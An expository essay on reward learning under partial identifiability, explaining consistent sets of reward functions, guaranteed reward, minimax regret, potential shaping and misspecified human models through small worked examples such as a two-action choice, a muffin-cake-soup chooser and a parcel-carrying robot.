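# How much true reward an algorithm can guarantee when the data do not identify the reward function

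## What is guaranteed, and what limits the guarantee

In reward learning, an algorithm infers a goal from data about people because the goal is too hard to write down directly. The data are usually demonstrations of a task or comparisons between two ways of doing it. The algorithm represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and uses the function it infers to choose how a machine will behave. Several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, and this can remain true even with unlimited data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) explains that if two reward functions lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations will distinguish them. An algorithm cannot respond to a difference that does not affect its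 data, which limits the reward it can guarantee.

The smallest case has two actions, a and b. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and the data do not show which. For example, the data might only record a person's behaviour in a setting where neither action was available. An algorithm that always picks the same action earns either 1 or 0, depending on which action is better. An algorithm that chooses by tossing a fair coin earns 1/2 on average in either case.

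No algorithm can guarantee an average reward above 1/2. Suppose it picks a with probability p. Its average reward is p if a is the good action and 1 − p if b is. These add up to 1, so the smaller is at most 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only when p = 1/2. Processing the data more cleverly does not help, because any procedure picks a with some probability p, which is the same in both cases.

### Policies, returns and regret

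The same reasoning carries over to tasks with many steps, which are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. In such a process, a system moves through a finite set of states. At each step it takes an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule, possibly randomised, for choosing an action in each state. Its expected return J(π; r) is the total reward it collects on average when the reward function is r. Skalse and colleagues let the process run forever and give later rewards less weight. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead add up rewards between 0 and 1 over a fixed number of steps.

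Under either convention, a fixed policy's expected return is linear in the reward. It is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward times the number of times the policy is expected to visit it, with later visits counting for less if there is discounting. These expected visit counts depend on the policy and the environment, not on the reward function. Suppose a cleaning robot's policy spends six of ten steps in the kitchen and four in the hall. If a kitchen step is worth 1 and a hall step 0.5, the return is 6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 8. If a kitchen step is worth 0 and a hall step 1, the return is 4. Under the average of those two reward functions, the return is 6, the average of 8 and 4.

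This is why we can compare a policy's returns under different reward functions by simple arithmetic. If a second reward function gives 1 − r wherever the first gives r, then any policy's returns under the two add up to H over H steps. The two-action case has H = 1. The best achievable return is not linear in the reward, because the best policy changes with the reward. In the two-action case, the best return is 1 under each of the two reward functions but only 1/2 under their average, which gives both actions a reward of 1/2.

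The true reward is the reward function that scores the finished policy, and the algorithm never observes it. Regret is the best achievable expected return under the true reward minus the return the policy gets. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong and measures their regret against an optimal agent that knows which environment it is in.

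An algorithm here is a map from data to a policy. Skalse and colleagues model the data source as a function of the true reward. Its output may be a single object, such as the expert's policy, or a probability distribution from which the algorithm receives samples. If the data source has the same output for two reward functions, the data cannot distinguish them, and the distribution of the algorithm's policies is the same under both, even if the algorithm is randomized. The same holds for agents that learn while they act. The agents that Everitt and colleagues consider choose each action based on the history so far, so they behave alike in any two environments that give the same probabilities to every observable history.

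The consistent set contains all the reward functions that could have produced the data under the stated assumptions. Lazzati and Metelli, like many others, call it the feasible set. If the data are an expert's policy and the assumption is that the expert acts optimally, the set contains every reward function under which that policy is optimal. The set can therefore shrink either because someone collects more informative data or because someone makes stronger assumptions. Stronger assumptions raise the stated guarantee but make it easier to doubt. The econometrician Charles Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". In the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) recommends starting from what the data show with no further assumptions and then adding assumptions one at a time.

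### Floors and ceilings

Writers on this subject use "lower bound" for two opposing kinds of claim, which causes a good deal of confusion.

A guarantee is a lower bound g on the true reward of a particular policy π, meaning that J(π; r) ≥ g for every reward function r in the consistent set. Proving it requires analysing that policy. Abbeel and Ng give a well-known example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm assumes that the expert's reward is a linear combination of known features, and it outputs a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

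An impossibility result shows that no algorithm can guarantee a true return above some value c. For every policy π, there is a reward function r in the consistent set, which may depend on π, for which J(π; r) is at most c. Papers often state such a result as a lower bound on worst-case regret, the largest regret that a policy has over the consistent set. The two statements are equivalent when the best achievable return is the same number M under every reward function in the set, because worst-case regret is then M minus the policy's lowest return. If the best achievable return varies across the set, the two statements may not be equivalent.

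Everitt and colleagues prove that when any true reward and any corruption of the signal are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The same factor appears in the two-action case, where always picking a has a worst-case regret of 1 and no policy gets below 1/2.

In the two-action case, the coin toss guarantees 1/2, and no policy can guarantee more. In harder problems, there may be a gap between the best known guarantee and the best known upper limit. Suppose the best known algorithm guarantees 0.4 and the best known impossibility result rules out any guarantee above 0.7. The best possible guarantee is then somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and either a better algorithm or a sharper proof could narrow that range. The impossibility result is not evidence that any algorithm can guarantee 0.7.

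Both kinds of claim concern the worst member of the consistent set, which is a demanding standard. Someone who thinks action a is 90 per cent likely to be the good one will pick a and expect to earn 0.9 on average over their beliefs, but the guaranteed reward of that policy is 0. Lazzati and Metelli defend the worst-case standard by arguing that in their setting there is no probability distribution over reward functions to average with, only the knowledge that the true one is in the set. Anyone who has a distribution they trust can reasonably aim for more than the guarantee, but their result then depends on that distribution.

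### Three scales

Guaranteed reward is a policy's lowest expected return over the consistent set. For the coin toss it is 1/2. Its worst-case regret is also 1/2, since the optimum is 1 and the coin toss earns 1/2 in either case. The minimax regret, which is the smallest worst-case regret any policy can achieve, is 1/2 in this example too. The remaining scale is the worst-case ratio of the optimum to what the policy earns, which is 2 here. This kind of ratio is known as distortion in work on voting.

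Regret and the ratio depend differently on how the rewards are written down. Adding 10 to the value of both actions makes one worth 11 and the other 10. The coin toss then guarantees 10.5 and its worst-case regret is still 1/2, but the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.05, even though the choice is the same. Multiplying the original rewards by 100 instead makes the regret 100 times larger and leaves the ratio at 2. To interpret a bound on regret, one therefore needs to know the range of the rewards, and to interpret a bound on the ratio, one needs to know what a reward of zero stands for.

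The scales can also favour different policies. In a version of the two-action case with unequal stakes, either a is worth 10 and b is worth nothing, or a is worth nothing and b is worth 1. The table shows the best policy on each scale and what it earns.

| Scale | Best probability of picking a | Return if a is worth 10 | Return if b is worth 1 | Value achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed reward | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
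| Worst-case regret | 10/11 | 9.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Ratio to the optimum | 1/2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Maximising the guaranteed reward means mostly picking b, because the return could be low wherever the prize is small. Minimising regret means mostly picking a, because missing the 10 loses more. The fair coin is still best only under the ratio. A claim such as "no algorithm can do better than half" is therefore incomplete unless it states the scale.

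### Too little data, and data of the wrong kind

Suppose now that each observation in the original two-action case points to one of the actions and is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An algorithm that follows a single observation guarantees 0.6. Following the majority of three observations guarantees 0.648, and following the majority of 101 guarantees about 0.98. If each observation is right only 51 per cent of the time, the algorithm needs roughly ten thousand of them to reach 0.98. At exactly 50 per cent, the two reward functions are indistinguishable, and the guarantee stays at 1/2 after any number of observations.

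Econometricians have long separated these two kinds of ignorance. *A general theory of identification* (2020) credits Tjalling Koopmans with coining the term "identifiability" in 1949 and with distinguishing finite-sample problems from "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is subject". Manski makes the same distinction and adds that identification can be partial, since data may restrict an unknown quantity to a range without fixing its value. A bound that shrinks to zero as the sample grows reflects a shortage of data, so collecting more data tightens it.

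In reward learning, it is easy to separate the loss caused by too little data from the loss caused by the kind of data. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note that if a demonstrator visits every state repeatedly, the observed action frequencies converge to the demonstrator's policy. They then assume the policy is known exactly and study which reward functions are consistent with it. Any remaining loss comes from the kind of data, and only a different kind of data or a further assumption can reduce it. In their setting, where the demonstrator's choices are somewhat random in a known way, observing the same demonstrator in a sufficiently different environment is enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

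Some ambiguity causes no regret. If one candidate reward function makes a worth 1, another makes it worth 2, and both make b worth nothing, the algorithm picks a and has no regret under either. Skalse and colleagues consider a data source good enough for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that use. Lazzati and Metelli object that this test gives only a yes or a no, even though two reward functions may have different optimal policies and yet differ so little that following the wrong policy loses almost no reward. They instead measure the smallest worst-case loss, which is the minimax regret when the task is to find a good policy.

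### An old observation

Researchers have long known that behaviour underdetermines reward. Cao and colleagues trace the question back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing optimal control. In machine learning, they credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. The extreme example is a reward function that gives every action the same reward, which makes every action optimal and is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Requiring the observed action to be the only optimal one helps little, since a function that gives that action any positive reward and the others zero explains the behaviour equally well. Manski makes the corresponding point about economics, that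 a person's choice shows that the chosen option is at least as good as the rest but not how the rest are ranked.

Two years after Russell's abstract, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. It called the size of this set "degeneracy" and proposed choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from other policies. A computer can find a definite answer this way efficiently, but the choice adds no evidence about which member of the set is the true reward function. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most methods in use still take an arbitrary member of the consistent set and optimise it as though it were the true reward. In the two-action case, such a method always picks a or always picks b, so its guaranteed reward is 0 and its worst-case regret is 1, twice that of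 the coin toss.

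## Finding the reward functions the data leave open

The first step in deriving a guarantee or a limit is to write down the consistent set. Each piece of data, together with an assumption about how the person produced it, gives a condition that the true reward must meet. Lazzati and Metelli list these conditions for the usual kinds of data in tasks with a fixed number of steps, and the table shows five of them. In the table, πE is the expert's policy and M(r) is the highest expected return achievable under the reward function r. A trajectory ω is the record of states and actions from one run of the task, and G(ω; r) is its total reward under r.

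| Data | Consistent set | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal expert | {r : J(πE; r) = M(r)} | No policy earns more than the expert's. |
| Expert within t of optimal | {r : J(πE; r) ≥ M(r) − t} | The expert's policy falls short of the best one by at most t. |
| Entropy-regularised expert, β known | {r : πE maximises J(π; r) + β·Ent(π)} | The expert gives up some reward for variety, at a known rate. |
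| Hard comparison, ω2 preferred to ω1 | {r : G(ω1; r) ≤ G(ω2; r)} | The preferred trajectory is worth at least as much. |
| Bradley-Terry comparison, ω1 preferred with frequency q | {r : G(ω1; r) − G(ω2; r) = ln(q/(1 − q))} | The frequency fixes the difference in worth. |

Ent(π) is the policy's expected entropy summed over the steps, and it is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. An expert who values entropy takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so researchers use such an expert to model a noisily rational person. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is a logistic function of the difference in their returns. If a person prefers ω1 to ω2 in 75 per cent of comparisons, the return of ω1 must be ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than that of ω2.

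### A small set worked out

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli give a small example in which a person can eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Her true rewards for the three foods, in that order, are (1, 0.99, −1), so she eats the muffin.

If the algorithm assumes that she is optimal, the consistent set contains every reward function that gives no option a higher reward than the muffin. It includes (1, −1, 0.9), in which she dislikes cake and enjoys soup, because her choice doesn't show how she ranks the other two. It excludes (0.99, 1, −1), which is almost exactly right. Allowing a shortfall of t = 0.01 admits that function, but also (0.99, −1, 1), which is badly wrong about the cake and the soup. Lazzati and colleagues use the shortfall M(r) − J(πE; r) to measure how poorly a reward function fits the demonstrations.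 The shortfall is 0.01 for both (0.99, 1, −1) and (0.99, −1, 1), and 2 for (−1, −1, 1).

Noisy behaviour is more informative if the algorithm knows the noise model. Suppose she eats the muffin on 60 per cent of days, the cake on 30 and the soup on 10, and the algorithm assumes she is an entropy-regularised expert with β = 1. In a one-step task, the difference in reward between two foods then equals the log of the ratio of their frequencies. The muffin is worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than the cake, and the cake is worth 1.10 more than the soup. The data leave open only a constant added to all three rewards, and since rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the muffin's reward is between 0.79 and 1.

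With several pieces of data, the set of reward functions left open is the intersection of the sets that each piece leaves open, so adding another piece can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. For example, the demonstration by the earlier expert with t = 0.01 is consistent with both (0.99, 1, −1) and (0.99, −1, 1). Adding a hard comparison in which she prefers cake to soup rules out the second.

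The intersection can also be empty. Suppose the algorithm assumes that the expert acts optimally and that her comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. She eats the muffin when she could have cake, but prefers cake to muffin in 60 per cent of comparisons. Her choice implies that the cake is worth no more than the muffin, while her comparisons imply that it is worth 0.41 more. No reward function satisfies both conditions, so at least one of the assumptions is false. However, false assumptions often leave the intersection non-empty.

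The set usually contains infinitely many reward functions. Returns are linear in the reward, so requiring the expert to be optimal gives one linear inequality for each competing policy, and both kinds of comparison also give linear constraints. A computer can therefore search the set with standard methods, without listing every reward function in it.

### Changes the data cannot reveal

In longer tasks, it is often easier to start with one reward function that fits the data and find which changes to it would leave the data the same.

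Multiplying the reward by a positive number leaves optimal policies and noiseless comparisons unchanged, but it changes how often a noisy person chooses the better option. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses it 73 per cent of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and 88 per cent of the time when its reward is higher by 2. Noisy data therefore identify the scale of the reward if the noise level is known. If the noise level is unknown, the scale remains unidentified, because a person with larger rewards and proportionally more noise would choose each option with the same probability.

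Adding a constant to the reward at every step raises the return of every run by the same amount if all runs have the same length. If runs can end early, the constant may change which run is best. Suppose a two-step run has a return of 5 and a ten-step run has a return of 3. Adding 1 per step raises these returns to 7 and 13, so the longer run is now better.

Potential shaping is more general. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, with Φ = 0 at states that end the task, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

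r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the discount factor γ multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. The added terms cancel along any run. After discounting, the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), the third adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. The positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next. What remains is −Φ(s₀), because the final term is zero if the task ends and shrinks to zero if it runs forever. Every run from the same starting state changes by the same amount, whatever the policy does.

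For example, let γ = 0.9, and let the potential Φ be 2 at the start, 5 at a middle state and 0 at the end. Going straight to the end adds 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2. Going through the middle adds 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 on the first step and −5 on the second, which is −4.5 after discounting, so the total is also −2. In a task that never ends, adding a constant k to every reward is a case of shaping, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state.

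The entropy-regularised expert shows why shaping turns up so often. Let V(s) be the value to this expert of being in state s, including the bonus for entropy. The expert's probability of taking action a is π(a|s) = exp[(r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s))/β], where E averages over next states. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = β ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observed policy fixes the first term on the right. V can be any function of the state, since every choice yields a reward function that reproduces the policy exactly. The last two terms are a shaping term with Φ = −V, averaged over next states. In the one-step muffin example, V is a single number, the constant that the data do not determine.

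Skalse and colleagues prove results of this kind for many types of data, assuming unlimited data of each type. Besides shaping, they use a change they call S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the average. For instance, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 3 and −1 have the same average as rewards of 1 and 1.

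| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert who sometimes takes each optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Policy of a noisily rational expert | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; any change to steps that no run can reach |
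| Bradley-Terry comparisons of fragments of any length | Only changes to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least those for Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole runs, plus positive scaling |

Comparing fragments removes the ambiguity from shaping terms because a person can reveal the reward of a single step by comparing it with an empty fragment, whose return is 0. Noisy comparisons leave less open than noiseless ones because the difference in return between two options can be inferred from how often the person picks the worse one. Skalse and colleagues point out that this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

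The first two rows concern complete policies. Recorded runs of an optimal expert leave more reward functions possible, since the expert may never enter some states. The rewards in those states can be almost anything, as long as they do not make entering them worthwhile.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. A noisily rational expert's policy therefore reveals, in principle, how all policies in that environment rank. An optimal expert's policy reveals which policies are best, but not how the others rank.

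### When the ambiguity costs nothing

Even if the consistent set is large, the minimax regret is 0 when one policy π is optimal under every reward function in it. In that case J(π; r) = M(r) for every r in the set, so π has no regret whichever r is the true reward.

Data from an optimal expert pass this test in the environment where the expert acted, because the expert's own policy is optimal under every member of the set. In the muffin example, an algorithm may still wrongly serve soup if it selects the function that gives all three foods a reward of 0. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under this assumption, someone who only ever eats muffins cannot be indifferent between muffins and another food, so the muffin is the only best choice under every remaining reward function.

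The data leave open a constant added to the reward of every answer to the same prompt, but this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a language model receives two prompts, the texts that users type in, equally often. The possible answers to the first are worth 2 and 1, and the possible answers to the second are worth 0.5 and 0. People compare only answers to the same prompt, and they prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time for the first prompt and 62 per cent for the second. Adding 5 to both answers to the first prompt and subtracting 3 from both answers to the second changes the values to 7 and 6 for the first, and −2.5 and −3 for the second. The frequencies stay the same because they depend only on the difference in value between the two answers to each prompt, which has not changed.

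Giving the better answer to both prompts earns an average reward of 1.25 under the first reward function and 2.25 under the second. Giving the worse answer to the first prompt lowers the average by 0.5 under either function. The constants change the average reward computed for a policy, but not which policy is best or how much reward a mistake loses.

This depends on the model having no influence over which prompts it receives. Suppose it has time to answer only one of the two. Under the original values it should answer the first prompt, where the best answer is worth 2, compared with 0.5 for the second. Subtracting 3 from the value of every answer to the first prompt leaves the comparison data unchanged, but the best answer to that prompt is then worth −1, so the model should answer the second. The same problem can arise in a conversation, where an answer affects what the user types next.

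Shaping terms become harmful when an algorithm computes them for one environment and uses them in another. For example, suppose a robot carries parcels through either a left corridor to room X or a right corridor to room Y, and one more step from either room ends the task. A reward function r gives 1 for taking the left corridor and 0 for everything else. Shaping r without discounting, using a potential of −5 at room X and 0 elsewhere, changes the reward for taking the left corridor to 1 − 5 = −4 and the reward for the step out of room X to 5. The left route is still worth 1 in total and the right route 0, so an expert, noisy or not, behaves the same way under both functions.

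Builders then change the left corridor so that it also leads to room Y. The recorded reward for going left is still −4, but the robot no longer receives the 5 for leaving room X.

| Reward function | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r with shaping | −4 + 5 = 1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

A robot that optimises the shaped function goes right, which loses 1 if r is the true reward, while a robot that optimises r goes left, which loses 4 if the shaped function is the true reward. Going left with probability 1/5 minimises the worst-case regret over this pair, giving a regret of 0.8 in either case. Larger potentials of either sign fit the old data equally well, so the minimax regret over all of them is unbounded unless the rewards have a known range.

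The harm comes from attaching the shaping term to the corridor instead of the room it leads to. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a reward averaged over next states is equivalent to the original only under the transition probabilities used to average it. If the robot had recalculated the shaping term for room Y, the terms would have cancelled as before. Recalculating it would not solve the wider problem, because data from the old building contain no case of the left corridor leading to room Y. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, many kinds of data do not constrain an action's average reward once its transition probabilities have changed.

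### When the model of the person is wrong

So far the true reward has always been in the consistent set. A false assumption about the person can exclude it from the set, and a guarantee computed from the set may then not hold for the true reward.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one the shopper noticed. A robot assumes that the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts, and concludes that the flashy packet must be worth at least as much. Under the shopper's true reward, however, the cheaper packet is worth more. Had the robot known that the shopper saw only one packet, the purchase would have imposed no condition on the reward function, and the set of reward functions consistent with the data would have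 been larger.

In one simulation by Freedman and colleagues, a person considers only routes across a grid that end at the goal. The robot assumes that the person also considered a route that avoids all the lava but ends elsewhere. The person demonstrates a long route that crosses some lava, and the robot infers a badly wrong reward. It earns 0.666 less than it would have with the correct assumption. But in randomised trials with five kinds of error about which options the person considered, the median loss was zero for every kind, although the worst kind sometimes produced losses about ten times the largest from two milder kinds.

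These examples involve a substantial mistake about the person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study what happens when the model is only slightly wrong, and they prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set and any assumed model, they construct a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state, and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two parameter settings. The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data, and they consider it unlikely to occur in practice.

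Their encouraging result bounds the average squared error by 2/c times the model's average error, which they measure by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the bound is 0.04. The result assumes strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c in every direction in which the reward parameters can change. In their experiments with gridworlds and a simulated lunar lander, using artificial biases and human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

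The assumption excludes the ambiguity this section describes. If adding a constant to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, the log-probabilities are flat in that direction, so no positive c exists. Hong and colleagues state that they assume a unique best-fitting reward and treat identifiability as a separate matter. Their bound therefore applies only after some other assumption has reduced the consistent set to a single reward function.

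Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise both that assumption and the use of distance between parameters. Two reward functions can have almost the same parameters but rank all policies in opposite orders, as 0.01r and −0.01r do. They instead use a distance that is 0 when two functions rank policies identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and around 0.5 when the functions are nearly unrelated. They prove that if the observed policy may be slightly inaccurate, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1.

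The size of this loss depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a noisily rational person with β = 1 values action a 0.02 more than action b, and so picks a 50.5 per cent of the time. An algorithm that observes the person picking a 49.5 per cent of the time infers the opposite ranking and chooses b. It loses all the reward there was to gain, which is only 0.02. The theorem is therefore alarming when regret is measured as a share of the possible range, but much less so when it is measured in the original units.

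Their results on the discount factor and the transition probabilities are harder to dismiss. An algorithm cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if its discount factor or transition probabilities differ at all from the person's. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.99, and we add 99 to the reward for the first step of a route and subtract 100 from the reward for the next step. The person discounts the 100 to 99, so the changes cancel and behaviour stays the same. At a discount factor of 0.98, the same changes add 1 to the value of the route, and proportionally larger changes would add more.

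Skalse and Abate give an example involving transition probabilities. On a slippery grid, two reward functions are indistinguishable because each gives 1 on average for choosing to move right and −1 for choosing to move left. On a grid where every move goes as intended, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. By contrast, under the standard noisy models, a mistake about how noisy the person is leaves the inferred ranking of policies correct.

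The discount example needs rewards of unlimited size. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, confusing a discount factor of 0.98 with 0.99 changes the value of a reward one step away by at most 0.01. The error still matters in long tasks, because a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth 0.37 at the higher factor and 0.13 at the lower. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the reward functions under consideration might avoid some of their negative results, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. Their theorems are also about the worst case, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to rule out a guarantee. The theorems are compatible with the mild errors Hong and colleagues saw in experiments, but such experiments cannot provide a guarantee.

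It is safer to compute the consistent set under every model of the person that one cannot rule out, and take the union. If any of those models is correct, the true reward is in the union. For a Bradley-Terry comparison whose true frequency could be anywhere from 70 to 80 per cent, the difference in worth is between 0.85 and 1.39. If the frequency pools the answers of people who disagree, the union has to include models of how their answers combine. The guarantee falls as the union grows. A planner is a map from a person's reward function to their behaviour, and if every planner remains possible, the union contains every reward function.

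## Deriving a bound from rewards the data cannot separate

Listing the reward functions that remain possible is not enough to determine how much reward an algorithm can guarantee. In the two-action case, the limit came from adding a policy's returns under the two reward functions. Using a weighted average instead of a sum extends this method to longer tasks, more reward functions and unequal stakes.

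### The argument in four steps

Let r1, ..., rk be reward functions and w1, ..., wk be nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The mean reward r̄ = w1·r1 + ... + wk·rk gives each action in each state the weighted average of its rewards under r1, ..., rk. As before, M(r) is the highest expected return achievable under r.

1. Choose r1, ..., rk so that the data have the same probability distribution under each of them.
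2. The algorithm's output then has the same distribution under each of them too. If the algorithm outputs one policy 30 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent of the time, its expected return equals that of a single randomised policy that chooses between the two at the start with those probabilities. Call this policy π. It is the same whichever ri is the true reward.
3. The largest of several numbers is at least their weighted average. The worst-case regret of π is therefore at least the weighted average of its regrets M(ri) − J(π; ri).
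4. Expected return is linear in the reward, so the weighted average of the returns J(π; ri) is J(π; r̄), which is at most M(r̄). Hence

worst-case regret ≥ w1·M(r1) + ... + wk·M(rk) − M(r̄).

The limit on guaranteed reward is shorter still. The smallest of several numbers is at most their weighted average, so the lowest return of π is at most J(π; r̄), and

guaranteed reward ≤ M(r̄).

Neither formula depends on the algorithm. Evaluating them requires solving k + 1 ordinary planning problems, one for each ri and one for the mean reward. Step 1 is usually harder, since it requires proving that the data have the same distribution. The bounds remain valid if the consistent set contains other reward functions, because extra candidates can only raise the worst-case regret and lower the guarantee.

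Any weights give a valid bound, but some give much stronger bounds. In the earlier example with unequal stakes, either a is worth 10 and b is worth 0, or a is worth 0 and b is worth 1. The table shows the bounds for four choices of weight.

| Weight on a being worth 10 | Guaranteed reward is at most | Worst-case regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
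| 1/50 | 0.98 | 0.2 |

Equal weights give a weak result because the large prize dominates the average. With a weight of 1/11, the two actions have the same mean reward, and both bounds equal what the best policies achieve.

The argument also works after the data have arrived. The algorithm has one policy, possibly randomised, for the data it received, so steps 3 and 4 apply to any reward functions in the consistent set, even if those data were more likely under some than under others. The bound is then on the regret given those data. When step 1 holds in full, the bound is on the average regret over all the data the algorithm might have received.

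### What it would be worth to know the true reward

The regret formula gives what decision theorists call the value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning the true reward before acting. Suppose the true reward is drawn at random, and is ri with probability wi. A person who learns the result before acting can use the best policy for it, and earns w1·M(r1) + ... + wk·M(rk) on average. A person who knows only the probabilities can do no better than optimise the mean reward, which earns M(r̄). The regret formula is the difference between these two amounts.

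In the parcel robot example from the previous section, after the builders changed the corridor, going left was worth 1 under the original reward function and −4 under the shaped one, and going right was worth 0 under both. If the original function has weight 4/5 and the shaped one has weight 1/5, going left earns 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 4 = 0 on average, the same as going right, so a robot that knows only the weights earns 0. A robot that knows the true reward function goes left under the original and right under the shaped one, and earns 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 0.8 on average. The value of knowing the true reward function is therefore 0.8, which equals the minimax regret found earlier.

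If a single policy is optimal under every reward function with positive weight, the ambiguity is the harmless kind described earlier and the value of knowing is zero. Otherwise the value of knowing is positive, and every algorithm has positive worst-case regret.

The bound holds for an algorithm facing one fixed, unknown reward function. The weights are used only in the proof, so the true reward need not be drawn at random. A flaw in step 1 can invalidate the bound, but unrealistic weights cannot, although they may be a good reason to care about average regret instead of the worst case.

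### Choosing the weights

For a finite set of reward functions, the best choice of weights makes both bounds exact, provided policies may be randomised. The proof treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other chooses one of r1, ..., rk. The regret is the first player's loss and the second player's gain. Von Neumann's minimax theorem covers finite games of this kind when both players may randomise. It implies that neither player gains from knowing the other's probabilities before choosing their own.

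If the policy player chooses first, the amount paid is the minimax regret. If the reward player chooses first, that player's probabilities are the weights, and the best reply is an optimal policy for the mean reward. The theorem makes these two amounts equal:

minimax regret = the largest value, over all weights, of w1·M(r1) + ... + wk·M(rk) − M(r̄).

By the same argument, with return in place of regret, the best guaranteed reward equals the smallest value of M(r̄) over all weights. The worst weights can differ between the two problems. Suppose two actions are worth 0.9 and 0.8 under one reward function and 0.1 and 0.2 under another. For guaranteed reward, the worst weights put everything on the second function, and the best guarantee is 0.2. For regret, the worst weights are equal, and the minimax regret is 0.05.

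A proposed answer can therefore be checked with an upper and a lower bound. If the parcel robot goes left with probability 1/5, its regret is 0.8 under either reward function, so the minimax regret is at most 0.8. Weights of 4/5 and 1/5 on the two reward functions prove that it is at least 0.8. Anyone given the policy and the weights can verify the result without knowing how they were found. If the two bounds differ, the minimax regret lies between them.

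The bound is exact only for the reward functions on the list. If the consistent set contains others, adding them may strengthen the bound. A finite list is sometimes enough even when the set is infinite. With hard comparisons and a fixed range for the rewards, the set has flat faces and finitely many corners. A policy's return is linear in the reward, and its regret is the largest of finitely many linear functions, so both reach their worst values at corners, and the list needs only the corners. That list can still be very long. With thirty state-action pairs, rewards between 0 and 1 and no comparisons, there are more than a billion corners.

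### Reversing the reward

Symmetry often makes the calculation easy by simplifying the mean reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data are the same under r and under the reversed function 1 − r. The equally weighted mean of these two functions is 1/2 for every action in every state. Every policy earns H/2 under this mean reward over H steps, so no algorithm can guarantee more than 1/2 per step. Everitt and colleagues use the pair r and 1 − r to prove their bound for corrupt reward signals.

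The regret bound is half the difference between the best and worst achievable returns under r. Suppose the cleaning robot can divide its ten steps between kitchen and hall in any way. A kitchen step is worth 1 under r and 0 under 1 − r, and a hall step is worth 0.5 under both. The best and worst returns under r are 10 and 5, so the worst-case regret is at least 2.5, and the guaranteed reward is at most 5.

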